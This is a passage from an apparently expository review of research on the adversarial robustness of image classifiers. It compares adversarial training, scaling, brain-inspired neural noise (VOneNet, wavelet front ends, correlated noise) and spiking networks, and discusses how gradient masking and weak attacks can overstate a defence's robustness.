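Adversarial training considerably lowers accuracy on clean images. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 81.2% of clean ImageNet photographs right, about ten points more than the larger, adversarially trained ResNet-101 in the table. Their training recipes differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the loss. Adversarial training also does not protect against other disturbances. Among the five adversarially trained networks that Geirhos's team tested, those with stronger adversarial training did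 worse on random degradations, and turning the picture by 90 degrees halved accuracy. One benefit was that the networks relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do.

### How much would scale help?

Bartoldson's team asked whether larger networks and more data could finish the job. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, at an epsilon of 8/255. Ordinary networks classify nearly all of these photographs correctly when nobody has altered them. The researchers trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images of the same kind and fitted a formula to the results. For training images of perfect quality, it reduces to

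L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays. The formula therefore predicts a ceiling, at about 90% accuracy under attack.

It also helped them choose a better balance of network size and data. Their best network reached 73.7% under attack, about three points above the previous record, and 93.7% on clean images. Reaching the ceiling by scale alone looks hopeless. They estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors, compared with roughly 10²¹ operations for their best network. They extrapolated a long way from one family of networks to get this estimate, and a better training method could change it.

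To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. On average they named about 64% correctly. If we assume that people would also correctly name every image the network did, human accuracy comes to 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. A network that doesn't give the original label for such an image has arguably done nothing wrong. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%, which leaves the gap at about 17 points.

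The comparison favours the humans, though, because the attack again targeted a network and not the people. The human figure also comes from only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the test.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer when a training photograph is altered slightly. It has no direct effect on how the network classifies images further from those photographs, and people might classify them quite differently. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the four classifiers in the table above.

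For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that one confidently labelled as one thing and the other as something else, such as a lion and a race car. The candidates came from an image generator rather than from photographs, and a program repeatedly varied the generator's inputs and kept the changes that sharpened the disagreement. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking could not have affected it. They obtained three images for each combination of classifier pair (six) and ordered category pair (56), or 1,008 in total. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

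Each classifier predicted individual human choices on the images made against it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time; guessing would give 50%. People mostly agreed with one another, so the majority answer of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers stayed close to chance even when all ten people gave the same answer or when people said they were certain. A finer analysis that accounted for confidence found a weak relationship with human choices for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

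The experiment's design guarantees part of this result. The two classifiers behind an image always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and agreement averaged over all four classifiers must be 50%. But the individual scores could have differed widely. Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorised the images as each classifier does in turn. When the simulated people matched ResNet-101, that classifier scored about 86% and the other three about 38% on average. Across the four simulations, the matching classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, whereas no classifier stood out in the real experiment.

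There is also a selection effect, because the search targeted each classifier's own oddities and nobody ran such a search on people. If an experimenter could find images on which one person's visual system behaves strangely, other people would also be bad at predicting that person's responses.

The way test images are chosen can change how people and machines compare, as an older dispute shows. Researchers cropped photographs until most people no longer recognised the object, then measured how sharply recognition fell at the last crop. Funke and colleagues report that it fell by 71 percentage points for people and only 14 for machines, which seemed to reveal something special about human vision. When other researchers chose the crops by testing a machine instead, the machine's recognition fell sharply and people's hardly changed.

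A fairer comparison uses classifiers that played no part in making the images. When Reznik's team tested each of the four on images made against the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. The 17 additional classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap of 14 points is much smaller than the headline result suggests. Even this figure may somewhat overstate the gap, because the additional classifiers were also adversarially trained and the images came from a search for disagreement among classifiers of that kind. Within the group of 17, more robust classifiers did not agree with people any better.

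Networks can also be too stable, keeping an answer when they should change it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs heavily without changing a network's answer. On CIFAR-10 the network stayed 100% correct, while the accuracy of a second network, standing in for a human viewer, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people had results in the same direction. Adversarial training did not prevent this, which makes sense because it rewards a network for keeping its answer.

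### Comparison with the visual cortex

Qian, Geisler and Wei compared networks with the brain more directly, using recordings from two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. Each monkey had 100 recording sites in IT and V4, the visual area that feeds into IT.

Decision variable correlation compares only the part of the responses that matters for the task. For two categories, such as boats and cars, a program finds the weighted sum of the monkey's neural responses that best separates them. This sum gives each image a score for how strongly the responses indicate "car" rather than "boat". The same procedure scores each image from the responses of a network's units. The correlation between the two sets of scores shows whether the same boats and the same cars are easy or hard to classify from the monkey's responses and the network's. A correction for noise uses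 how well two halves of the same monkey's recording sites, or of the same network's units, agree with each other.

The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. Correlation with the monkeys averaged 0.29 for 43 standard networks, 0.27 for nine adversarially trained networks, and 0.24 for 13 networks with very large training sets. Among the standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less. The adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another (0.69), so the training seems to lead different designs to a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. The exact values are uncertain because they come from only two monkeys and a small sample of cells. The animals were also not performing any task.

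Other evidence suggests adversarial training makes networks more like biological vision. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks change what people see and how monkey neurons fire far more than perturbations from standard networks do. Reznik and colleagues also cite work on hearing by Skrill and colleagues (2026), in which adversarially robust networks were substantially better at predicting responses across the human auditory cortex.

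Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image but still produced a similar response in a network's output unit. When they maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the images from an adversarially trained network more easily than those from a standard one. This advantage shrank when they instead maximised the difference in the network's deeper layers.

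These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of similarity between networks and people. A network may respond to the same small changes as a person does and still rank ordinary boats and cars differently, or draw its boundaries elsewhere in unfamiliar images. Adversarial training directly targets only the response to small changes.

### What training can replace

All these networks consist of simple artificial units and learn by gradient descent. None uses chemical signals or keeps adjusting its connections during a test. The best still match people on many common corruptions, so human-level accuracy on those corruptions does not require biological machinery. It does not require resemblance to the brain either, since the networks trained on very large datasets correlated least with the monkeys in Qian's comparison.

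More training data has closed most of the earlier gap between people and networks, so that gap is no longer good evidence that human robustness comes from some feature of nerve cells. Such a feature may still play a role, but much of the old human advantage could have come from practice, which is consistent with the earlier rough count of the frames a child sees.

Practice is a poor explanation for people's resistance to adversarial perturbations. People don't grow up seeing images computed to mislead a network, yet small perturbations that defeat one hardly affect them. Adversarial training has made single artificial units as robust as the monkey cells that Guo's team attacked, but it takes a lot of computation and still leaves the best ImageNet classifiers wrong on more than a third of attacked images. A mechanism borrowed from the brain would be useful if it gave the same protection with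 less computation, or added to that protection.

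## Does the randomness of nerve cells protect perception?

When an animal sees the same picture twice, a cell in its visual cortex usually fires a different number of spikes each time. This neural variability might be one reason why small perturbations affect brains so little. A system that has learned to work despite random changes in its own signals may also tolerate small changes to its input. Engineers can test this idea more directly than most ideas about the brain, because they can add noise to an artificial network and then remove it.

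### Where the variability comes from

Much of the noise arises at synapses, where an arriving spike often releases no transmitter. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* gives an average release probability of 0.2 to 0.8, and experiments in living animals suggest the lower end. If ten spikes reach a cell at about the same time, three might trigger a release on one occasion and six on the next. Ion channels, the protein pores that let current through a cell's membrane, add to the noise. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, heat makes them open and close at random.

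Networks of cells can amplify these small disturbances. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 cells and about 36 million synapses. When they switched off all the randomness and added one spike to one cell, the activity of the whole network soon took a completely different course. With the randomness switched on, two runs that started from the same state were more than halfway to being unrelated within 20 milliseconds.

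Researchers disagree about how noisy individual nerve cells are. Cells respond very precisely when an experimenter repeatedly injects the same current, and *Neural variability, or lack thereof* suggests that synaptic noise mostly averages out when a cell adds up many inputs. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* (Carandini, 2004) found that the voltage inside cells varied little from trial to trial. The firing threshold amplified these small differences, because a voltage just below it produces no spikes and a voltage just above it produces some.

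Some of the variability is not random either. For example, when an animal's alertness changes, the activity of many cells changes with it. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* (Lin, Okun and colleagues, 2015) largely explains the variability that cells in visual cortex share with two factors: a gain that scales all their responses together, and an offset that shifts each cell's response by a different amount.

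Models usually simplify all this to the Poisson rule, under which the variance of a cell's spike count equals its mean. A cell that fires 9 spikes on average has a standard deviation of 3, and one that fires 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so the noise grows with the response but shrinks relative to it. Real cells follow the rule only loosely. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, separated changes in a cell's underlying firing rate from the irregularity of its spikes at a given rate. They concluded that Poisson irregularity is "a rare exception, not a rule", and that irregularity decreases from visual areas to higher sensory-motor areas.

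### Why training with noise can help

Suppose a classifier draws a flat boundary between cats and dogs, and a training image of a cat lies at distance d from it. If we add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the noisy copy lands on the wrong side with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This probability is 31% if d is half σ, but only 2.3% if d is twice σ. Training penalises these errors, so it pushes the boundary away from the data.

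This makes the noise a form of regularisation, which is anything that steers training away from solutions that fit the training examples but work badly on slightly different ones. Engineers have also used other random disturbances for this purpose, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

But random noise barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' networks resist attacks on handwritten digits. As in the earlier worked example, random changes mostly cancel out in the direction that matters to an attacker. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An attack that changes each value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.74 in the attack's chosen direction, while noise of the same strength per value typically moves it only 0.03 in that direction. Noise therefore has to be much stronger per value than the attack it is meant to protect against.

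Randomised smoothing, a method that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter introduced in 2019, turns this protection into a guarantee. The network classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh normal noise added to its pixels, and the most common answer wins. If the top answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the winner, where

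R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top answer from the others. If the network gives the top answer on 90% of noisy copies, that boundary is 1.28σ from the image. An attacker who moves the image straight towards it by 1.28σ, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5, lowers the share to 50%, and a smaller move leaves it above 50%. Any other boundary that gives the same 90% takes at least as large a move.

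Unlike a score against a particular attack, this guarantee holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it covers only small changes to the image. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, each value changes by about three brightness steps out of 255. On a 224-by-224 image, each changes by less than half a step. The noise is also very heavy, with a σ of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and estimating the probabilities means running the network many times for each image. Randomised smoothing shows what ordinary noise can do without copying anything from the brain.

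### A simulated visual cortex

The best-known attempt to use the brain's own kind of noise is VOneNet. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first layers of ordinary image-recognition networks with a model of the primate primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The model has three stages:

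1. A bank of Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns, responds to edges of different widths and orientations. The researchers drew the filters' properties from measurements of V1 cells, and training never changes them.
2. Half of the units imitate simple cells, which ignore negative filter outputs. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two shifted copies of a filter, so that the exact position of an edge matters less.
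3. Every unit receives independent random noise with a variance equal to its activity, as in the Poisson rule. The researchers scaled the activity to match monkey cells over 25 milliseconds, when an average response is only about 0.3 spikes.

The rest of the network learns in the usual way, with the noise switched on during both training and use. The table compares a VOneNet built from ResNet-50 with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, giving the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each classified correctly.

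| Network | Clean images | Small white-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

VOneNet almost matched adversarial training under attack, lost much less accuracy on clean images and needed no attacks during training. But the test attacks were very weak. The stronger L-infinity attack changed each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255, and the weaker one by at most a quarter of a step. The ImageNet classifiers in the previous section faced changes of up to four steps.

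To find out which parts mattered, Dapello and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, far more than any other change. Accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly, so the noise helped only against attacks. Consistent with this, Piper, Oliveira and Marques later improved a network's accuracy on corrupted images by about 12% in relative terms by putting a simulated retina with no noise stage in front of it (*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, 2024).

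However, adding the same noise after the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's overall improvement. In another test, the researchers trained VOneNet with noise but switched the noise off during the attack and the final classification. The network kept more than half of its gain, which suggests that its later layers had learned features that small perturbations disturb less.

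### Hiding a perturbation in the noise

Noise during use adds a second kind of protection, which Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) investigated in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. If a noisy network sees one image many times, its responses form a cloud rather than a point, and a slightly altered image produces another cloud. When the two overlap enough, a particular response could have come from either image, so later layers have little basis for treating it differently.

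The researchers tested this by training a simple linear classifier to separate the two clouds. It made many mistakes on weak attacks, and fewer as the attacks grew stronger and the network's accuracy fell. Adversarially trained networks kept the responses to altered images close together as the signal passed through the layers, whereas noisy networks let these responses spread but also spread the responses to clean images.

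The drawback is that stronger noise also makes the clouds of different objects overlap. In a network trained on small photographs, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level. The team found a similar optimum in a network that recognised spoken words, where they added the noise after a simulated ear. At the best noise level, the network was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one.

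The more cells carry a signal, the less a given amount of independent noise can hide. Suppose an attack shifts one cell's response by a tenth of its standard deviation. An observer who knows both response distributions and sees a single response would guess correctly whether the image was altered only 52% of the time. With 400 such cells and independent noise, the observer could combine the responses and be right 84% of the time, and with 10,000 they would almost never be wrong. VOneNet's front end has about 1.6 million units, so independent noise can hide only perturbations that shift each unit very little. A linear classifier trained on a limited number of responses may also miss differences that a better observer would find. Noise that cells share does not average out like this.

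### When noise only confuses the attack

A random defence can also score well through gradient masking, which means that it hides useful gradients from the attack. The network still has weaknesses, but this attack does not find them. Noise can mask gradients because every run of the network produces a different one, and a gradient that mostly reflects one random draw sends the attack in a nearly random direction.

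The remedy is an adaptive attack that averages over the noise. At each step, the attacker runs the network K times on the same image and uses the mean gradient:

g = (1/K) × Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(x + δ, ηₖ), y)

Here ηₖ is the noise in run k, L is the error score, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Averaging over K runs shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of √K. If the random part is ten times as large as the useful part, averaging ten runs leaves it about three times as large, and the attacker needs 10,000 runs to bring it down to a tenth of the useful part. Dapello and colleagues cite 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues in which averaging over the noise or repairing broken gradients often made such defences far less effective.

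To guard against gradient masking, the VOneNet team averaged ten gradients at every step of the attack and made sure that gradients could pass through the noise stage. They also found that more steps made the attack stronger and that a large enough perturbation brought accuracy down to zero, as it should if the gradients are useful. The experiment with the noise switched off is further evidence, because no randomness was left to confuse the attack. Gradient masking therefore probably does not explain most of VOneNet's gain. Whether that gain would survive larger perturbations was a separate question.

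### Wavelets against monkeys

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) tested the VOneNet front end on CIFAR-10 at the standard epsilon of 8/255. They also built an alternative front end that was not based on measurements of monkeys. It applies a scattering transform, a fixed sequence of mathematical filters called wavelets that describes an image at several scales, and then adds normally distributed noise of the same strength to every unit. Both front ends fed a small convolutional network.

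Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step. They used 20 steps and averaged ten gradients at each one. They also used a version of AutoAttack designed for random networks. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Front end or training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, nerve-cell noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
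| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Random filters, nerve-cell noise | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Wavelets, plain noise (σ = 0.1) | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets, plain noise (σ = 0.2) | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Under PGD, the model with the V1 front end classified 9.5% of images correctly, while an adversarially trained model with almost the same clean accuracy classified 31.5% correctly. The two methods nearly tied in the original VOneNet paper, but that result did not hold once the attack reached standard strength.

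The wavelet version did better, with up to 24.8% accuracy under attack, but the noise needed to reach that figure cut its accuracy on clean images from 76.4% to 46.1%. The fairest comparison is at the weaker noise level, where the wavelet version classified about twice as many attacked images correctly as the V1 front end, with only slightly lower accuracy on clean images. It still did worse than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images.

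AutoAttack is usually a harder test than plain PGD, and it did lower the scores of the adversarially trained network and the networks without noise. But every noisy network scored higher against AutoAttack than against plain PGD, probably because the noise disrupted AutoAttack's search despite its averaging. Judged by AutoAttack alone, the V1 front end would appear slightly more robust than adversarial training. Each network's lowest score is the best guide to its robustness, and by that measure the V1 front end scored 9.5% and the adversarially trained network 26.2%. Even the lowest scores may overstate the robustness of the noisy networks, since ten gradients per step may not be enough to average out the noise.

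Su and Kempe used a network with only three convolutional layers and kept the default settings of a front end designed for much larger photographs. A deeper network or retuned filters might narrow the gap. But a defence that works only against changes of one brightness step or less offers little practical protection, because an attacker can make larger changes.

### Noise with a structure

The noise discussed so far was independent from unit to unit, but real nerve cells share some of their noise. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether correlated noise works better. They trained a small network to recognise clothing in 28-by-28-pixel images and recorded how its internal responses changed when they attacked or distorted the images. They calculated the covariance of these changes, which describes how much each unit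 changes and which units change together.

Next, they added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images. The noise was therefore strongest in the directions that attacks tend to push the responses. This should move the decision boundary away from the data in those directions, without adding as much confusion between classes.

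With the correlated noise in the second layer and an epsilon of 0.10 (about 25 brightness steps), the network still classified 54% of images correctly. Unstructured noise of the same total variance gave 26%, and uncorrelated noise that varied in strength between units gave 37%. Correlated noise had no advantage in the first layer, where it gave 49%, compared with 50% for unstructured noise and 56% for uncorrelated noise of varying strength.

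Preble and colleagues got similar protection when they derived the structure from the network's responses to images with simple random noise rather than to attacks. But for natural distortions, the structure had to match the distortion closely. Noise based on motion blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 30% to 64%, but most types of noise did little against distortions other than the one they were based on. A brain that relied on this method would need a suitable noise pattern for every kind of disturbance, or some way to combine patterns.

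It is unclear how well the attacks handled the randomness. Preble and colleagues used ready-made attacks from a software library. They describe no averaging over the noise and do not specify whether the attacks used gradients from the noisy network or from the original one. All the scores under attack could therefore be too high. The comparison between types of noise is also uncertain, because noise concentrated in the directions that attacks exploit might spoil gradients especially well. Square, an attack that uses no gradients, gives some reassurance. At an epsilon of 0.16, accuracy against it was 75% with correlated noise and 59% with unstructured noise, although randomness can mislead that kind of search too. The paper is also inconsistent about its main attack, reporting 55% at an epsilon of 0.166 in the text but 33% at 0.16 in a table.

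Even taken at face value, the results show that correlated noise works less well than simpler methods. Under a PGD attack, adversarial training kept 74% of images correctly classified, compared with 57% for correlated noise. Adding plain noise to the input image also generally protected the network better than correlated noise did against weak and medium attacks.

### Is it the biology or the noise?

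So far, nerve-cell noise has not beaten a non-biological substitute. Dapello and colleagues found in 2021 that VOneNet performed about as well with normally distributed noise as with noise that followed the Poisson rule. This result helps the idea that noise protects brains, because real cells rarely follow that rule.

Su and Kempe's results seem to contradict this. With the V1 filters, plain noise gave almost no protection, and only the nerve-cell version reached 9.5%. But the nerve-cell noise was also stronger. By Su and Kempe's formula, its standard deviation is about 0.76 even when a unit is silent, compared with 0.35 for the strongest plain noise they tried with these filters. Plain noise may have failed because it was too weak rather than the wrong kind.

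Other biological details matter little. When Dapello's team drew the properties of the V1 filters evenly from the biological range instead of matching how often they occur in monkeys, accuracy under attack did not change measurably. The link between predicting V1 responses and withstanding attacks, which inspired VOneNet, also looks weaker. The correlation was 0.85 across 30 networks, but removing VOneNet's noise destroys most of its robustness, even though the network still predicts V1 responses about as well. A close match to V1 is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

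The filters still matter, because noise behind random filters gave almost no protection against PGD. Joel Dapello told Quanta Magazine that it was "a pretty open question" why noise works so much better with some filters than with others. The success of wavelets suggests that the reason is a mathematical property they share with V1 filters, such as separating an image into scales and orientations, rather than the details of living cells.

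The evidence suggests that randomness helps mainly by regularising the network during training, and that it also gives some protection during use by hiding very small perturbations. An engineer can get either benefit from ordinary random numbers. VOneNet's practical advantage is that it resists tiny perturbations without the extra computation of adversarial training. Combining the two methods, as its designers suggested, would be a better use of VOneNet than replacing adversarial training with it.

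It is harder to say whether noise protects an actual brain, because these experiments added noise to artificial networks and did not remove any from a brain. Preble and colleagues cite an analysis of mouse visual cortex that supports the idea that noise is greatest in directions irrelevant to the task, which would be useful. But Lin's team described a gain and an offset shared by many cells. That pattern is much simpler than the one Preble's team built, and it may not line up with the directions an attacker would choose.

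If noise protects people mainly by hiding perturbations, they should be easier to fool when they look longer, because the noise shrinks relative to the signal. Under the Poisson rule, a response that averages 0.3 spikes in 25 milliseconds has a standard deviation nearly twice its mean. Over 250 milliseconds at the same rate, the standard deviation is little more than half the mean. Gaziv and colleagues found little difference between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. This does not rule out a protective role for noise. Their perturbations may have been too large for noise to hide at any viewing time. Growing up with noisy cells could also train the brain to resist perturbations however long it looks.

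## Do spikes and analog chemical signals make a network harder to fool?

Ordinary random numbers can substitute for the noise of nerve cells, but people who argue that brains are more robust also credit the brain's electrical and chemical signals with smoothing out small disturbances.

### How a signal travels

A nerve cell adds up graded voltage changes along its dendrites, and stronger input makes these changes larger. They usually shrink as they spread towards the cell body, although some dendrites boost them with electrical events of their own. Stronger input also produces more spikes or earlier ones, but not bigger ones.

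Some cells also connect through gap junctions, protein channels that let current flow directly between neighbours in either direction. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and acetylcholine act more slowly and widely, changing how strongly cells respond to their other inputs.

The common picture of an analog brain and a digital machine is therefore too simple. A spike either happens or doesn't, much like a digital signal. The output of an artificial unit is close to continuous, since a standard 32-bit number can take more than 8 million values between 1 and 2. A simulated spiking cell that runs for four time steps can send only 16 different patterns. (Real spikes can occur at any moment, so their timing is continuous.)

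### What a simulation could copy

Chirimuuta's argument that the brain's material matters is based on energy, as described earlier. The usual reply is that robustness depends only on how a system's answers vary with its inputs, so a computer that gives the same answers as a brain to the same inputs is just as robust.

Suppose a program reproduces the brain's score for every category to within η, on every image an attacker could make. Its score for the brain's top category can be at most η too low, and its score for any other category at most η too high. If the brain's top score leads by more than 2η under every permitted perturbation, the program always gives the same answer as the brain. The program only needs to give the right answers with the right probabilities. It doesn't have to match the brain spike for spike, which would be hopeless in a circuit as chaotic as the one Nolte's team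 simulated.

This assumes that a computer can approximate the relevant physics, which most scientists accept but nobody has shown for a whole brain. The approximation must also be accurate on the worst images, and the recordings from monkeys showed that a good fit to ordinary photographs does not guarantee that accuracy.

Even if the reply is right, a simulation may need too much computing power or run too slowly. Learning may also fail to find the robust solution, even though the computer could run it. Thresholds or electrical smoothing might help learning find better solutions, which would be a good reason to copy them. Researchers can test this by building these features into artificial networks.

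### Networks that spike

Most spiking networks use a simplified cell called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. At each time step, its voltage V keeps a fraction λ of its old value and takes in some new input I:

V(t+1) = λV(t) + (1 − λ)I(t+1)

If V reaches the threshold, the cell sends a spike and its voltage returns to zero.

With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a steady input of 1.5 brings the voltage to 0.75 and then 1.125, so the cell fires on the second and fourth steps. An input of 1.6 also produces two spikes in four steps, so the difference of 0.1 disappears. But an input of 1.34 produces two spikes and an input of 1.32 only one, because with 1.32 the voltage reaches just 0.99 on the second step. The threshold removes some small changes and magnifies others, and an attacker can look for cells that are close to firing.

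Thresholds also make training difficult. Gradient descent needs to know how much a cell's output would change if its voltage rose slightly. For a spike the answer is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Trainers therefore run the network forwards with real spikes but calculate gradients as if each spike had a smooth slope. A common choice for this surrogate gradient is

g(x) = α / (2[1 + (παx/2)²])

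where x is the distance of the voltage from the threshold and α sets the sharpness. With α = 4, the slope is 2 at the threshold and 0.18 at a distance of 0.5. With α = 20, it is 10 at the threshold and only 0.04 at the same distance. A sharper curve is closer to the true step, but it leaves almost no gradient from cells that are far from firing.

### Do spikes resist attack?

Spikes and analog chemical signals do not make a network harder to fool without a special defence. In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that credited discrete input signals with some built-in robustness. But their own spiking network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% on clean images to 0.8% under a PGD attack with an epsilon of 4/255.

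Most claims of robustness now concern spiking networks with an added defence. These claims are hard to check because a white-box attack, like training, needs gradients and has to use a surrogate for them. The surrogate doesn't affect the finished network's answers, as *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* points out, so an attacker can choose a better one than was used in training. Researchers have often reused the training surrogate in their attacks. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* that this can make attacks ineffective and give a false sense of security.

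*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients and found that the attack's success rate depended heavily on which one was used, although earlier work had found that the choice made little difference to training. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), one network scored 26.5% against an attack based on firing rates and 19.7% against an attack that tried several surrogates.

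Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough recent check in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*. Their attack gives every cell its own surrogate curve at every time step and sets the curve's sharpness by the cell's recent average distance from the threshold. Cells that stay close to firing get a sharp curve, while those that stay far from it get a wide curve that still passes on some gradient. The researchers also designed a search that adapts its step size and works better with inaccurate gradients.

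The table shows their results for spiking networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various forms of adversarial training. Epsilon was 8/255 and each attack ran for 100 steps. The standard attack used the surrogate from training.

| Network | Correct on clean images | Success of standard attack | Success of new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.7% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| With limits on the weights | 80.0% | 70.8% | 86.4% |
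| With a penalty that makes gradients sparse | 77.9% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| TRADES, a variant that balances clean and attacked accuracy | 81.1% | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial training, parallel spiking neurons | 77.4% | 78.5% | 98.6% |

The network in the last row uses a type of cell that has no reset and processes all time steps at once. An earlier attack, derived for a different type of cell, succeeded against this network only about 44% of the time. A researcher who relied on that attack would have thought the network resisted most attacks, when it resisted almost none.

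Poor gradients were the main problem. On the first network, the new search with the old surrogate did no better than the standard attack (75.1%). The new surrogate reached 84.1% with the old search and 88.4% with the new one. An older attack slightly outperformed the new attack when the input consisted of random spikes. Success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, so even these figures probably overstate the networks' robustness.

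Zha's team proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training and instead penalises the network for keeping image details that do not help to identify the category. The defended network classified 47.6% of images correctly under PGD at 4/255 and 26.7% at 8/255, which would be impressive for a network never trained on attacks. But the attack took only seven steps and used a surrogate gradient. Given Wang's results, those scores need a stronger test before anyone treats them as real robustness.

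Weak gradients can also make adversarial training less effective. For spiking networks, this training usually generates perturbations with five to ten PGD steps and the ordinary surrogate gradient, so the network trains on weak attacks. Training with stronger attacks might produce more robust spiking networks than the ones in the table.

### Spikes compared with ordinary units

Loose comparisons with ordinary networks give no sign that spikes help, but none of this evidence shows that they make a network worse. The most robust network in Wang's table gets at most about 23% of attacked images right. Bartoldson's ordinary network reached 73.7% at the same epsilon, but it was far larger and trained on far more images. The small adversarially trained network that Su and Kempe tested scored 26.2% in its hardest test.

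Bu (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of network more directly and concluded that leaky integrate-and-fire cells do not provide strong enough security. The paper suggests this is because layers of these cells communicate mainly through firing rates, so a train of spikes acts as a coarse version of the number an ordinary unit would send. An attack that estimates gradients from the rates can then largely ignore the individual spikes.

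The way engineers build robust spiking networks also counts against spikes as the source of the protection, because much of the robustness comes from training a non-spiking network. Schmolli's team found that adversarial training from scratch was impractical for spiking networks with very few connections. They instead trained an ordinary network against attacks, removed most of its connections and copied the remaining weights into a spiking network. They then set each layer's firing threshold from the inputs it received on training images, and finished with a shorter round of adversarial training.

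Learning rules that look more biological can cause the same confusion. Some replace backpropagation's exact error signals with signals sent through fixed random connections. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that networks trained this way appeared more robust to standard attacks, and traced part of the effect to the random connections. An attack that follows the same random signals is poor at finding the network's weaknesses. The researchers therefore built a hybrid attack that copies the weights into a network with ordinary gradients. They also studied non-spiking networks, so the problem is not specific to spikes.

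The case for spikes is stronger on energy use than on robustness. A spike is either 0 or 1, so the receiving cell can add a weight without multiplying it first. Zha and colleagues estimate that one 32-bit multiplication and addition uses 4.6 picojoules on an older type of chip, compared with 0.9 for an addition alone. By this estimate, their defended spiking network uses about 56% less energy per image than an ordinary one. The estimate covers only arithmetic, not the energy used to move data, which can be large.

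### Electrical smoothing in the retina

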